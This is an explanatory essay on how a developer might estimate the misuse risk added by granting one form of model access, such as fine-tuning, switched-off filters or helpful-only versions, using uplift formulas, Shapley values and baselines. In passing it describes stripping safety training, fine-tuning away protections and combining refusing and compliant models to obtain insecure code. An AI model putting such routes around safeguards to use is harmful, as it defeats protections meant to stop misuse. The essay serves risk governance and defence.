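# How to Estimate the Misuse Risk Added by a Single Form of AI Model Access

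## Forms of model access and the risks they carry

Model access is what people outside an AI company can do with one of its models. Most can type a request and read the reply. Some can also read the model's reasoning, use the model with its filters switched off, train it further on their own material, or download a complete copy. Each of these permissions is an access affordance, and the affordances a person already has form their access bundle. Any affordance might help someone who wants to break into computer networks, work towards a biological weapon, or do other harm. When someone asks for another affordance, the developer needs to know how much risk granting it would add, not just the model's total risk.

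A large language model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. To write, it turns the input into layers of intermediate numbers (activations), scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one and repeats the process. Developers build some safeguards into the weights through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They also add safeguards outside the weights by monitoring accounts for abuse and running classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and replies.

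### What a developer can grant

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sorted permissions into three levels. They had in mind outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, but the levels apply to anyone with access. Someone with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had already borrowed the three names from software testing.

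Querying is the simplest form of black-box access. Raw reasoning text, also black-box, is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Reading it can help someone tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to. With the filters switched off, classifiers no longer block requests or replies. A helpful-only model is a version that has not been trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues also list checkpoints, which are copies of the model from various points in training. An early checkpoint may predate the safety training.

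Switching off the classifiers removes a different safeguard from providing a helpful-only model. With the classifiers off, an ordinary model still refuses many harmful requests. A helpful-only model will write the harmful answer, but working classifiers may then block it. Either permission may add little risk alone and a great deal once the other is in place, so an estimate has to start from all the permissions a user has.

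Log-probabilities are a grey-box affordance. The model's raw score for a token is its logit. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, then under the standard sampling rule the model picks that token with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), so that log *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so a full list of log-probabilities holds nearly all the information in a list of logits. Evaluators like log-probabilities because they can show how likely a rare reply is without repeated sampling. A reply that the model gives once in ten thousand tries would otherwise take thousands of queries to observe. Log-probabilities have become harder to get. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message that OpenAI's servers return when a developer requests them from its reasoning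 models.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the holder supplies. On a hosted service, the developer runs the training, keeps the altered weights on its own servers and lets the holder query the resulting model. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access when the holder chooses the data, and as white-box access when the holder also chooses the loss function, the formula that defines what the training rewards.

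White-box access also lets a user see all of a model's activations and change them partway through the calculation, whereas grey-box access may only let a user see some of them. A white-box user can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number in the model or its input would raise or lower a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a particular reply. Training uses gradients, as do some of the most efficient searches for inputs that defeat a safeguard.

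This taxonomy has no separate category for access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its servers. Casper and colleagues call the strongest version of this "de facto white-box" access, in which the user can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. A user who can download the weights can also copy the model.

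### Single affordances and bundles

Estimating the risk added by one form of access requires a permission that the developer can grant or withhold separately from other permissions. Only some entries in the taxonomy meet this condition.

| Permission | Depth in Charnock and colleagues | Single affordance or bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Black-box | Single |
| Raw reasoning text | Black-box | Single |
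| Filters off | Black-box | Single if one filter goes, a bundle if all do |
| Helpful-only model | Black-box | Single |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Single |
| Fine-tuning on the holder's own data | Grey-box | Single, though it can also remove refusals |
| Activations | Grey-box in part, white-box in full | Reading them is one affordance, changing them another |
| Gradients | White-box | Single |
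| Weights | No entry | Bundle of everything above, plus copying |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest commercial example of a single affordance. Anthropic launched both in June 2026 on the same underlying model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 lifts the cyber safeguards for its users, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Defenders who move from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 therefore gain roughly one affordance, while the rest of their access stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows the same split in the successor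 models, with separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

Access to the weights is at the other extreme. Someone who downloads them is no longer subject to the developer's classifiers and monitoring, can read every activation and gradient, and can fine-tune with any data and any loss. Making a helpful-only version then takes modest further work. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Unlike users of a hosted service, however, whoever holds the weights must supply the hardware to run the model.

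Charnock and colleagues also define three access levels, each of which deliberately combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. They interpret the levels as corresponding to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

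The taxonomy orders permissions by how much of the model's interior the holder can reach, not by how dangerous they are. The lowest level, AL1, includes helpful-only versions and switched-off classifiers. For someone who wants step-by-step help with an attack, these are probably more useful than a full set of activations, which takes expertise to use.

Other writers define the categories differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts reasoning text as grey-box, and places fine-tuning and helpful-only models in a fourth category, "outside-the-box", together with source code and training data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating incidents, grey-box access means logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions. An estimate should name the specific affordance, such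 as fine-tuning, because a policy that grants "grey-box access" may or may not allow it, depending on whose definition the drafters used.

### Who gets access, and what can go wrong

The public queries models with the safeguards on. Paying developers do the same through a programming interface (API), and some have also had access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning. Vetted researchers and professionals may get filters lifted for their own field. Anthropic has programmes for this, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 announces two access tiers for approved cyber defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Contractors include the outside red-teaming organisations that Anthropic engaged to attack Fable 5's classifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that by January 2026 outside evaluators had received reasoning text and helpful-only versions in a few pilots, but hardly ever model internals.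 Evaluators want more access because querying alone can miss a dangerous ability, and a developer may then release the model because of a false negative. How much deeper access helps depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's resources. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another, while extra queries and computing power mattered more for measuring unequal treatment of two groups.

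Each grant of access can add two kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the expected harm that the person with access does with the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack. Security risk is the expected harm that other people do later because parameters, design details or knowledge of the safeguards' weaknesses were stolen or leaked through the access. Even an honest tester can add security risk by finding a way past a classifier and storing the notes insecurely.

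The balance between misuse risk and the risk of exposing the model's design or parameters depends on the form of access. A helpful-only model that the holder can only query mostly poses a misuse risk. Log-probabilities mostly pose a risk of exposure because they can reveal details of the architecture. A model computes its thousands of token scores from a much smaller internal list of numbers, and the pattern across many outputs can show how long that list is. Log-probabilities can also guide a search for inputs that get past refusals, as Casper and colleagues note, but they offer no direct help with an attack in the world. Activations and gradients carry greater risk, since Charnock and colleagues warn that they could help a holder reconstruct parameters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general point that, setting resources aside, stronger access brings an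 auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

Even plain querying carries some security risk, because a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's replies, a practice called distillation. Each query used for this may look harmless. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill Claude and warns that distillation can put near-frontier abilities into models released without appropriate safeguards.

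Misuse and leaks also call for different remedies. Screening applicants and logging their requests works mainly against misuse. Against leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, secure document rooms and limits on what each evaluator can see. Revoking access stops further misuse through the developer's service, but it cannot stop knowledge of a weakness from spreading once someone has shared it. If the weights have been published, revoking access cannot stop misuse either. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the misuse risk from published weights "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities, because copies can circulate and run on private systems where no one can monitor them.

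### Adding fine-tuning to querying

Suppose a developer already lets a researcher query a model with its trained refusals and classifiers in place, and the researcher asks to fine-tune it as well. Further training can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts do not, and the researcher wants to know whether the model has any. The developer would run the training on its own servers, so the weights would stay there.

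Current practice gives the developer little guidance. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations new to it in May 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's stated reason was commercial rather than the danger of fine-tuning. In an email to developers quoted by the software company Tessl, it said that newer models follow instructions well enough that prompting is cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers need anything else.

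Fine-tuning access may give a researcher something close to a helpful-only model. Toh and Jain cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. A careless researcher could also leak the training examples used to remove the protections. But Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. The developer can also keep running its classifiers on the altered model's replies. And a researcher with bad intentions could download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without anyone's permission.

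Whether the developer should say yes therefore depends on how much more harm to expect if this researcher can fine-tune the model as well as query it. The estimate should also cover anyone who gets hold of the researcher's account, and it should take into account what the same person could already do with the best model that anyone can download.

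## What marginal uplift means for one form of access

The researcher who wants to fine-tune a model will have one more tool if the developer agrees. Marginal uplift is the extra harm to expect from that one tool. Take an affordance *a*, the bundle *S* that the person already has, a threat actor *T* and a counterfactual baseline *B*. Then

*U*(*a* | *S*, *T*, *B*) = E[harm | *S* + *a*, *T*, *B*] − E[harm | *S*, *T*, *B*].

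E stands for expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The threat actor is a class of attacker with a certain motive, skill, budget and access, such as a lone amateur or a state agency. The baseline is whatever that attacker could still use if the developer refused access, such as search engines, textbooks and open-weight models. Which of these to include is a separate question.

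The baseline appears in both terms because an attacker who gains fine-tuning still has the open-weight model on their own computer, and will use whichever tool or mix of tools seems to work best. It would therefore be wrong to test the developer's model and the open-weight model separately and subtract one score from the other. Uplift can be negative, for instance if a new permission draws an attacker from a private copy of an open model to a service that logs requests.

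If a successful attack does the same damage with or without the affordance, the change in the attacker's chance of success can serve as a proxy for the change in harm. The examples below use this proxy, measured in percentage points. A full estimate also needs the number of attackers and how often they try.

### Absolute risk, model uplift and release risk

Absolute risk is E[harm | *S* + *a*, *T*, *B*] with nothing subtracted. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success, nearly all of that chance may come from tools that anyone can get. The absolute risk is then high and the uplift is low. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that absolute risk is also harder to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. A comparison can be informative even when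 both probabilities are uncertain. For example, if an analyst misjudges how hard it is to obtain some material, the error affects both terms and part of it cancels.

Measuring the uplift of a whole model means comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who do not. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a broader comparison. Its baseline is the risk when attackers use no large language models at all, estimated from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice, and it counts any risk that language models add as marginal. If ordinary querying already supplies most of the help, that figure could be large even though fine-tuning adds almost nothing.

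The marginal risk of a release usually means the risk added by publishing a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the term this way, and says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Letting one group fine-tune a hosted model grants far less access than publishing the weights, so its risk needs a separate estimate.

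### From model releases to single permissions

The debate over open-weight models took the idea of marginal risk largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at the time were drawing opposite conclusions from similar facts. Some had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and others replied that the same information was on the internet. The paper proposed asking how much risk open models add to what closed models or older technologies already make possible. It set out six steps for answering that question, based on threat modelling in computer security. The right-hand column adapts each step to one form of access.

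| Step | For an open-weight release (Kapoor and colleagues) | For one affordance |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Name the misuse, the method, the attackers and their resources | The same, for the people who would get the affordance, including by theft or deceit |
| Existing risk | How much of this misuse happens without open models | How much harm the same people could do with their present bundle and the baseline |
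| Existing defences | Technical and legal measures, such as spam filters and criminal law | The same, plus the developer's own safeguards, less any that the affordance removes |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those risks and defences | How attackers with the affordance do against otherwise identical attackers without it |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could deal with the added risk | The same, plus whether the developer could screen the use of the affordance or revoke it |
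| Uncertainty and assumptions | How capabilities, costs, attackers and defences might change | The same, plus what else the developer is likely to grant |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the studies could not by themselves show that open models had added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

They also assessed two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use language models too. This judgement concerned the models of early 2024, and they expected such risks to change as capabilities and defences did. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images altered digitally without the subject's consent. People had long made such images in Photoshop,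 but users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, then pass the result to others with no special skill. Fine-tuning accounts for much of the difference, so this analysis comes close to estimating the uplift of one affordance.

The framework also allows comparisons with something other than the status quo. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of comparing an open release with API access, and warn against assuming that the API is safe, since its safeguards can fail. An estimate of the uplift from one affordance may compare two hosted services from the same developer that differ in only one permission. This makes the evidence easier to collect, because the developer controls both services and can test them on the same tasks.

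Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only threats that someone has thought of. Both limits remain when the framework is applied to a single form of access. The uplift formula also leaves out the benefits of access. If the researcher's fine-tuning exposes a dangerous ability before the developer releases the model, that benefit should count in the decision about access but not in *U*.

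### Why the order of grants matters

Suppose a developer is considering two permissions for a group of outside testers: access without filters and access to a helpful-only model. One of the testers may be an attacker. The attacker's chances, using invented figures, are as follows.

| Testers have | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither permission | 2% |
| Filters off only | 3% |
| Helpful-only model only | 3% |
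| Both | 10% |

An attacker with only one permission still faces the other safeguard. Switching off the filters adds 1 point if the developer does it first, but 7 points if the testers already have the helpful-only model. The points added by the helpful-only model likewise depend on whether the filters are already off. "Switching off the filters adds one point" is therefore incomplete without a description of the testers' other access.

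The two grants add 8 points between them in either order, since 1 + 7 = 7 + 1. In symbols,

*U*(*a* and *b* | *S*) = *U*(*a* | *S*) + *U*(*b* | *S* + *a*).

A developer who estimates each permission as if it were the only one gets 1 + 1 = 2 points, when the actual total is 8. Estimating each as if the other were already in place gives 7 + 7 = 14 points, which is too high.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask how much of a disease each of several causes explains. Their "sequential attributable fraction" has the same form as the uplift formula. It is the share of cases that would disappear after removing a set of risk factors and one more, minus the share that would disappear after removing the set alone. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example from work by Eide and Gefeller. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic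 cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. Dust therefore accounts for 10.0% when counted after smoking, but it might account for a different share if counted first.

One way to give each factor a single number is to average over every possible order. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. Filters-off adds 1 point if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

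(1 + 7) / 2 = 4 points.

The helpful-only model also gets 4, and the two add up to the full 8. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists the attractions of this method: the shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and the order of joining makes no difference. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) makes the stronger claim that only the Shapley value satisfies a certain set of desirable properties for dividing a group's blame among its members.

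The method becomes laborious as the number of affordances grows. Eight affordances have 40,320 possible orders and form 256 different bundles. For large sets of risk factors, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* recommends averaging over at least 1,000 randomly chosen orders. That would help less here, because most of the effort goes into measuring an attacker's success with each bundle, and 1,000 random orders of eight affordances would include nearly all 256 bundles.

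#### Which figure to use

A developer deciding whether to grant the next permission should use the incremental figure. Suppose the testers already have the helpful-only model and ask for the filters to come off, and the developer thinks the research justifies up to 5 points of added risk. Removing the filters would add 7 points, so the developer should refuse, but it would agree if it went by the Shapley value of 4. Now suppose the testers have neither permission, will never get the helpful-only model, and ask for the filters to come off for research that justifies up to 3 points of added risk. Removing the filters would add only 1 point, so the developer should agree, but it would refuse if it went by the Shapley value.

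Often the developer does not know whether the other permission will follow. Let *q* be the probability that it will, whatever the developer decides now. The expected uplift of the present grant is then

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 7 = 1 + 6*q* points.

At *q* = ½ this comes to 4, the same as the Shapley value. So for two permissions, the average is the right guide to a decision when the other permission is as likely as not to be in place. If the developer has a better estimate of *q*, it should use that instead. If granting one permission would make the developer certain to grant the other, which it would otherwise refuse, then granting the first adds all 8 points.

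A review of the whole scheme should weigh everything the testers have achieved against 8 points, the amount that closing the scheme would remove. The average is useful for dividing a total, for example when charging two research programmes for their shares of a monitoring budget. Tracking the total also guards against gradual accumulation. A developer that approves any request adding less than 1 point could approve ten requests at 0.9 points each and end up 9 points worse off without breaking its rule. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" version of this across the industry, in which several companies each relax their safeguards by an amount that looks small.

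### Substitutes and complements

Two affordances are complements if having one raises the uplift of the other, and substitutes if having one lowers it. The sign of one quantity tells them apart. Writing *p* for the chance of success, it is

*p*(both) − *p*(*a* only) − *p*(*b* only) + *p*(neither).

In the example, this is 10 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 6, so the permissions are complements. Fine-tuning and a helpful-only model are more likely to be substitutes, since an attacker could use either to get past refusals. Suppose the chances were 2% with neither, 8% with either one alone and 9% with both. Whichever came first would add 6 percentage points, and the other would add 1. A developer that had already given access to a helpful-only model would then gain little safety by withholding fine-tuning.

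The tools in the baseline can also be substitutes or complements. An open-weight model that does the same job as the affordance is a substitute and reduces the uplift, but one that supplies what the developer's model withholds is a complement and can increase it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They used three versions of Claude 3, which nearly always refused the harmful tasks, and several weaker open models, which usually complied but often lacked the skill. On a task of writing insecure code, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time, without anyone bypassing Claude's refusals.

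These results let us apply the uplift formula to real measurements. Here the affordance is ordinary querying of Claude 3 Opus with its refusals intact, and the baseline is one or more open models. The figures without Claude are the better results from two single-model tests that Jones and colleagues ran.

| Open models in the baseline | Success without Claude 3 Opus | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
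| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |
| All three, attacker picks the best option | 25.3% | 49.7% | 24.4 points |

Claude 3 Opus added about 24 percentage points for an attacker free to choose among the three open models. A developer that tested each model separately would see 0% for Claude and 25.3% for Mixtral, and might conclude that Claude added nothing. The gain depended heavily on the pairing and was modest with Mixtral. Jones and colleagues used programming questions written by AI and had GPT-4 judge the results, and all of these models are now old. These figures are evidence that safe models can complement each other, but they reveal little about how much today's models would add.

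Williams and colleagues cite this finding in criticizing a policy, adopted by several AI companies, that lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They say misuse risk would stay the same only if three conditions held: attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The same conditions matter for a single affordance. An open model does little to reduce the uplift for an attacker who has never heard of it or cannot get it running, however well it scores in laboratory tests.

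Reviewing items one at a time can also miss risks that come from complements. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) studies add-on skills for AI agents, where skills that are harmless separately can do damage in combination. With *n* skills, the number of possible chains of length *k* can grow roughly as *n*ᵏ, so a reviewer who checks each skill individually may miss most of the risk. The experiments used simulated effects in a controlled setting, so they do not show how common such combinations are in practice.

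### When several sources would each be enough

The uplift formula is a version of the legal but-for test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test has a well-known weakness when any one of several acts would be enough to cause the harm. Suppose three developers each offer equivalent helpful-only models to the same poorly vetted customers. An attacker has a 2% chance of success with none of the models and a 10% chance with one, two or all three. If any one developer withdrew, the attacker would use another's model and still have a 10% chance. Each developer can therefore truthfully report zero uplift, even though together they have raised the attacker's chance of success by 8 percentage points.

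Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts usually apply the but-for test but depart from it in these cases. If two people start separate fires, each big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge and destroy it, the law holds both people liable even though neither fire was necessary. One proposed replacement, the NESS test, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm.

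Williams and colleagues give an example closer to the position of AI companies. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four, and by the same reasoning the but-for test assigns none of the harm to any mine. Some courts would nevertheless hold every company liable. Each mine also counts as a cause under the NESS test, because any two mines form a sufficient set and neither is enough alone. The Shapley value assigns each mine a fifth of the harm.

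The legal analogy has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly do not impose liability when the overdetermining causes are omissions, meaning failures to prevent harm. A mine's failure to provide masks might count as an omission, and so might a developer's failure to build a filter, but granting someone a new permission looks more like an act.

At least one company has written a but-for test into its safety policy. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". All three developers in the example could pass that test.

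#### Why the but-for measure still suits decisions

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a 1984 book that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. His example was two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Parfit (1988) withdrew this claim in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft. He now argued that for someone deciding what to do, other people's acts are part of the circumstances. A person can only choose between the outcomes that their own options would produce.

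This argument is strong when applied to the three developers. If one of them refuses access because its Shapley share of the harm is 8/3, or about 2.7 points, and the other two carry on as before, the refusal prevents no attacks and the honest testers lose their research. The Shapley share is a poor basis for this decision because it doesn't measure how much the developer can change the harm by refusing.

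Parfit's argument does not justify every developer in ignoring the problem, because uplift is an expected value and developers are rarely certain what others will do. He notes that holding back may do good if there is even a slight chance that enough others will too. Suppose each of the other two developers has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing its model. The remaining developer then has a 1% chance of being the attacker's only source, so its uplift is 1% of 8 percentage points, or 0.08 points. For an attack that would kill a million people, that is 800 additional expected deaths per attempt. An uplift estimate of exactly zero would have hidden the need to ask whether the research is worth that risk.

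A developer's choice may also change what other developers do. In Parfit's case, if the two gunmen had agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong when he agreed, because agreeing made the other more likely to fire. Williams and colleagues fear that one AI company's weaker safeguards could similarly prompt others to weaken theirs. An estimate that holds competitors' behaviour fixed leaves this effect out. The uplift formula can include it if the harm in each term reflects how competitors would respond.

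The answer also depends on who is deciding. A regulator that could stop all three developers at once would compare 10% with 2%, so its but-for figure is 8 points. The same is true for the three developers if they can make a binding agreement.

None of this settles who is to blame after an attack. Parfit treated that as a separate question. He held that desert, if it exists at all, depends on what people intended and tried to do, so two gunmen who each meant to kill are equally guilty even though neither made a difference. Other philosophers reject both his later view of right and wrong and his separation of the two questions. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, defends the view that an act can be wrong because it tends to cause a harm, even if the harm would have occurred without it. On that view, a developer could act wrongly by granting access even if the uplift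 is zero.

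## Choosing the baseline for comparison

The uplift formula does not specify the counterfactual baseline *B*, and the choice can change an estimate by a factor of several. In a hypothetical example, a small team has a 1% chance of completing a certain attack with only search engines and textbooks, 6% with every tool it can get today, and 7% if it can also fine-tune a particular hosted model. Fine-tuning adds 1 percentage point over today's tools, but the team that can fine-tune is 6 points more likely to succeed than it would be with only search engines and textbooks. Both figures are correct, but readers learn very little from either one unless the developer names the baseline.

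### The candidate baselines

| Baseline | What the attacker has without the affordance | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search and textbooks | No modern AI | Measuring what AI adds as a whole | Few attackers are limited to this now |
| AI of a fixed past year | For example, the best models of 2023 | Tracking how risk changes over time | Becomes harder to reconstruct each year |
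| The developer's own existing access | The person's present bundle | Isolating the new permission | Leaves out everything other people supply |
| A competitor's hosted model | A rival's service, with its safeguards | Checking whether attackers would simply go elsewhere | Hard to test from outside |
| Best open alternative | The most useful thing anyone can get without permission | Predicting what a refusal would achieve | Can change with every release |

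Even a policy that names its baseline can be vague. Amazon's February 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, looks for uplift beyond what published research and "existing tools" such as search engines already provide. It is unclear whether "existing tools" includes other companies' models.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if the baseline includes current AI, it is unclear whether that means the company's own systems as well or only its competitors'. The formula resolves this for a single affordance, because the bundle *S* includes whatever the person can already do with the developer's models. *S* excludes a helpful-only model that the developer has given to somebody else, unless this person could get access to it too.

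A competitor's hosted model is awkward to use as a baseline because the developer has to find out how capable it is and how good its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues warn that public descriptions may exaggerate a model's performance, and that some safeguards are invisible from outside. Overestimating the model or missing its safeguards makes the competitor's service look more dangerous than it is, and so makes the risk added by the developer look smaller. An open-weight model is easier to assess because the developer can download it and run the tests itself. The European Union's code of practice may also treat the two kinds of baseline differently. Williams and colleagues read it as permitting comparisons with open models when a company sets its security measures, but find it less clear whether a company may use competitors as a baseline for safety measures.

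When deciding on a request for access, a developer needs a baseline that includes everything an attacker would have after a refusal: the current bundle of access, ordinary tools, the best open alternative, and rival services to the extent that the attacker could get past their safeguards. A fixed past year, such as 2023, is a useful baseline for tracking total risk but not for this decision, because refusing the request would not remove what has become available since then.

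### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. The name is loose, since ChatGPT was already widely used that year. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which type they used.

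If evaluators drift towards post-AI baselines, which include the AI models already available, every new model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose three companies take turns releasing models, and each release raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point over the best model then available. After four rounds, the chance has risen by 12 points, yet every company can truthfully report that none of its releases added more than 1 point. Even a company that adds up the increases from all its own releases will find only 4 points, because its rivals' releases raised the baseline in between. Comparing the last release with a fixed year before the first release would show the full 12-point increase.

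A moving baseline also affects decisions about a single permission. Suppose a developer refuses to allow fine-tuning in January because it would add 5 points of risk. In July somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, the uplift falls to 1 point, and the developer allows it. Refusing now prevents less misuse because attackers have another way to do the same thing, not because fine-tuning has become safer. The July decision may well be correct, although total risk is higher than in January.

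In a 2025 report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described the drawbacks of a fixed baseline. A standard fixed in 2023 gives consistency, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The Forum also acknowledges the danger of a moving baseline, which it calls "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety practice, in which an analyst estimates the risk before safeguards and the risk that remains after them. A dangerous release by another company does not lower either estimate.

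Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the most demanding. Developers cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model once it is released, so preparation has to begin while every individual release still looks harmless. Someone also has to decide what "unacceptably high" means, and a post-AI figure alone cannot show when risk has reached that level.

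### Finding the best open alternative

A developer should compare against the model or tool that would help most with the particular attack, which may not be the best-known open-weight model. Rankings can change even within one field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks that each tested one hacking skill, but worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on a simulated attack with 32 linked steps. An analyst interested in long intrusions would therefore choose a different baseline from an analyst interested in finding single flaws. For an attack with several stages, the best baseline may be a combination of tools.

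The analyst should then assume that the attacker will modify the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, so an attacker may only have to download one. Testing the model as its developer released it, with its refusals intact, would make the baseline too weak.

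Adding knowledge that a model never had is harder. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. They also cite one ineffective attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. What counts as reasonable modification therefore depends on the attacker. An amateur can remove refusals, but assembling a specialist training set may take a team with money and expertise.

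Both models need the same elicitation effort, meaning the same time spent on prompts, tools and further training to bring out their best performance. If researchers spend a month tuning the hosted model and an afternoon on the open one, some of the measured uplift will come from the extra tuning. AISI acknowledges that its July tests probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did no elicitation specific to them. OpenAI put a lot of effort into gpt-oss in its 2025 study but compared the specially trained version with models that had not had the same training.

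The comparison should also include running costs. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for the companies' own hosted services, which AISI did not use for the open models. An attacker who wants privacy would have to rent or buy hardware and get the model working on it. Using someone else's server avoids that work but gives the host a chance to notice the misuse. The analyst should price the route the attacker would probably take.

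Finally, the baseline needs a date. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model when AISI tested it for the July report, but newer models had overtaken it by the autumn. A usable record might read "Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026, refusals removed, ten working days of elicitation, tested on rented hardware in December 2026." The developer can then rerun the comparison when a stronger open model appears, and should expect to rerun it more than once if it has granted the permission for a year.

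### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

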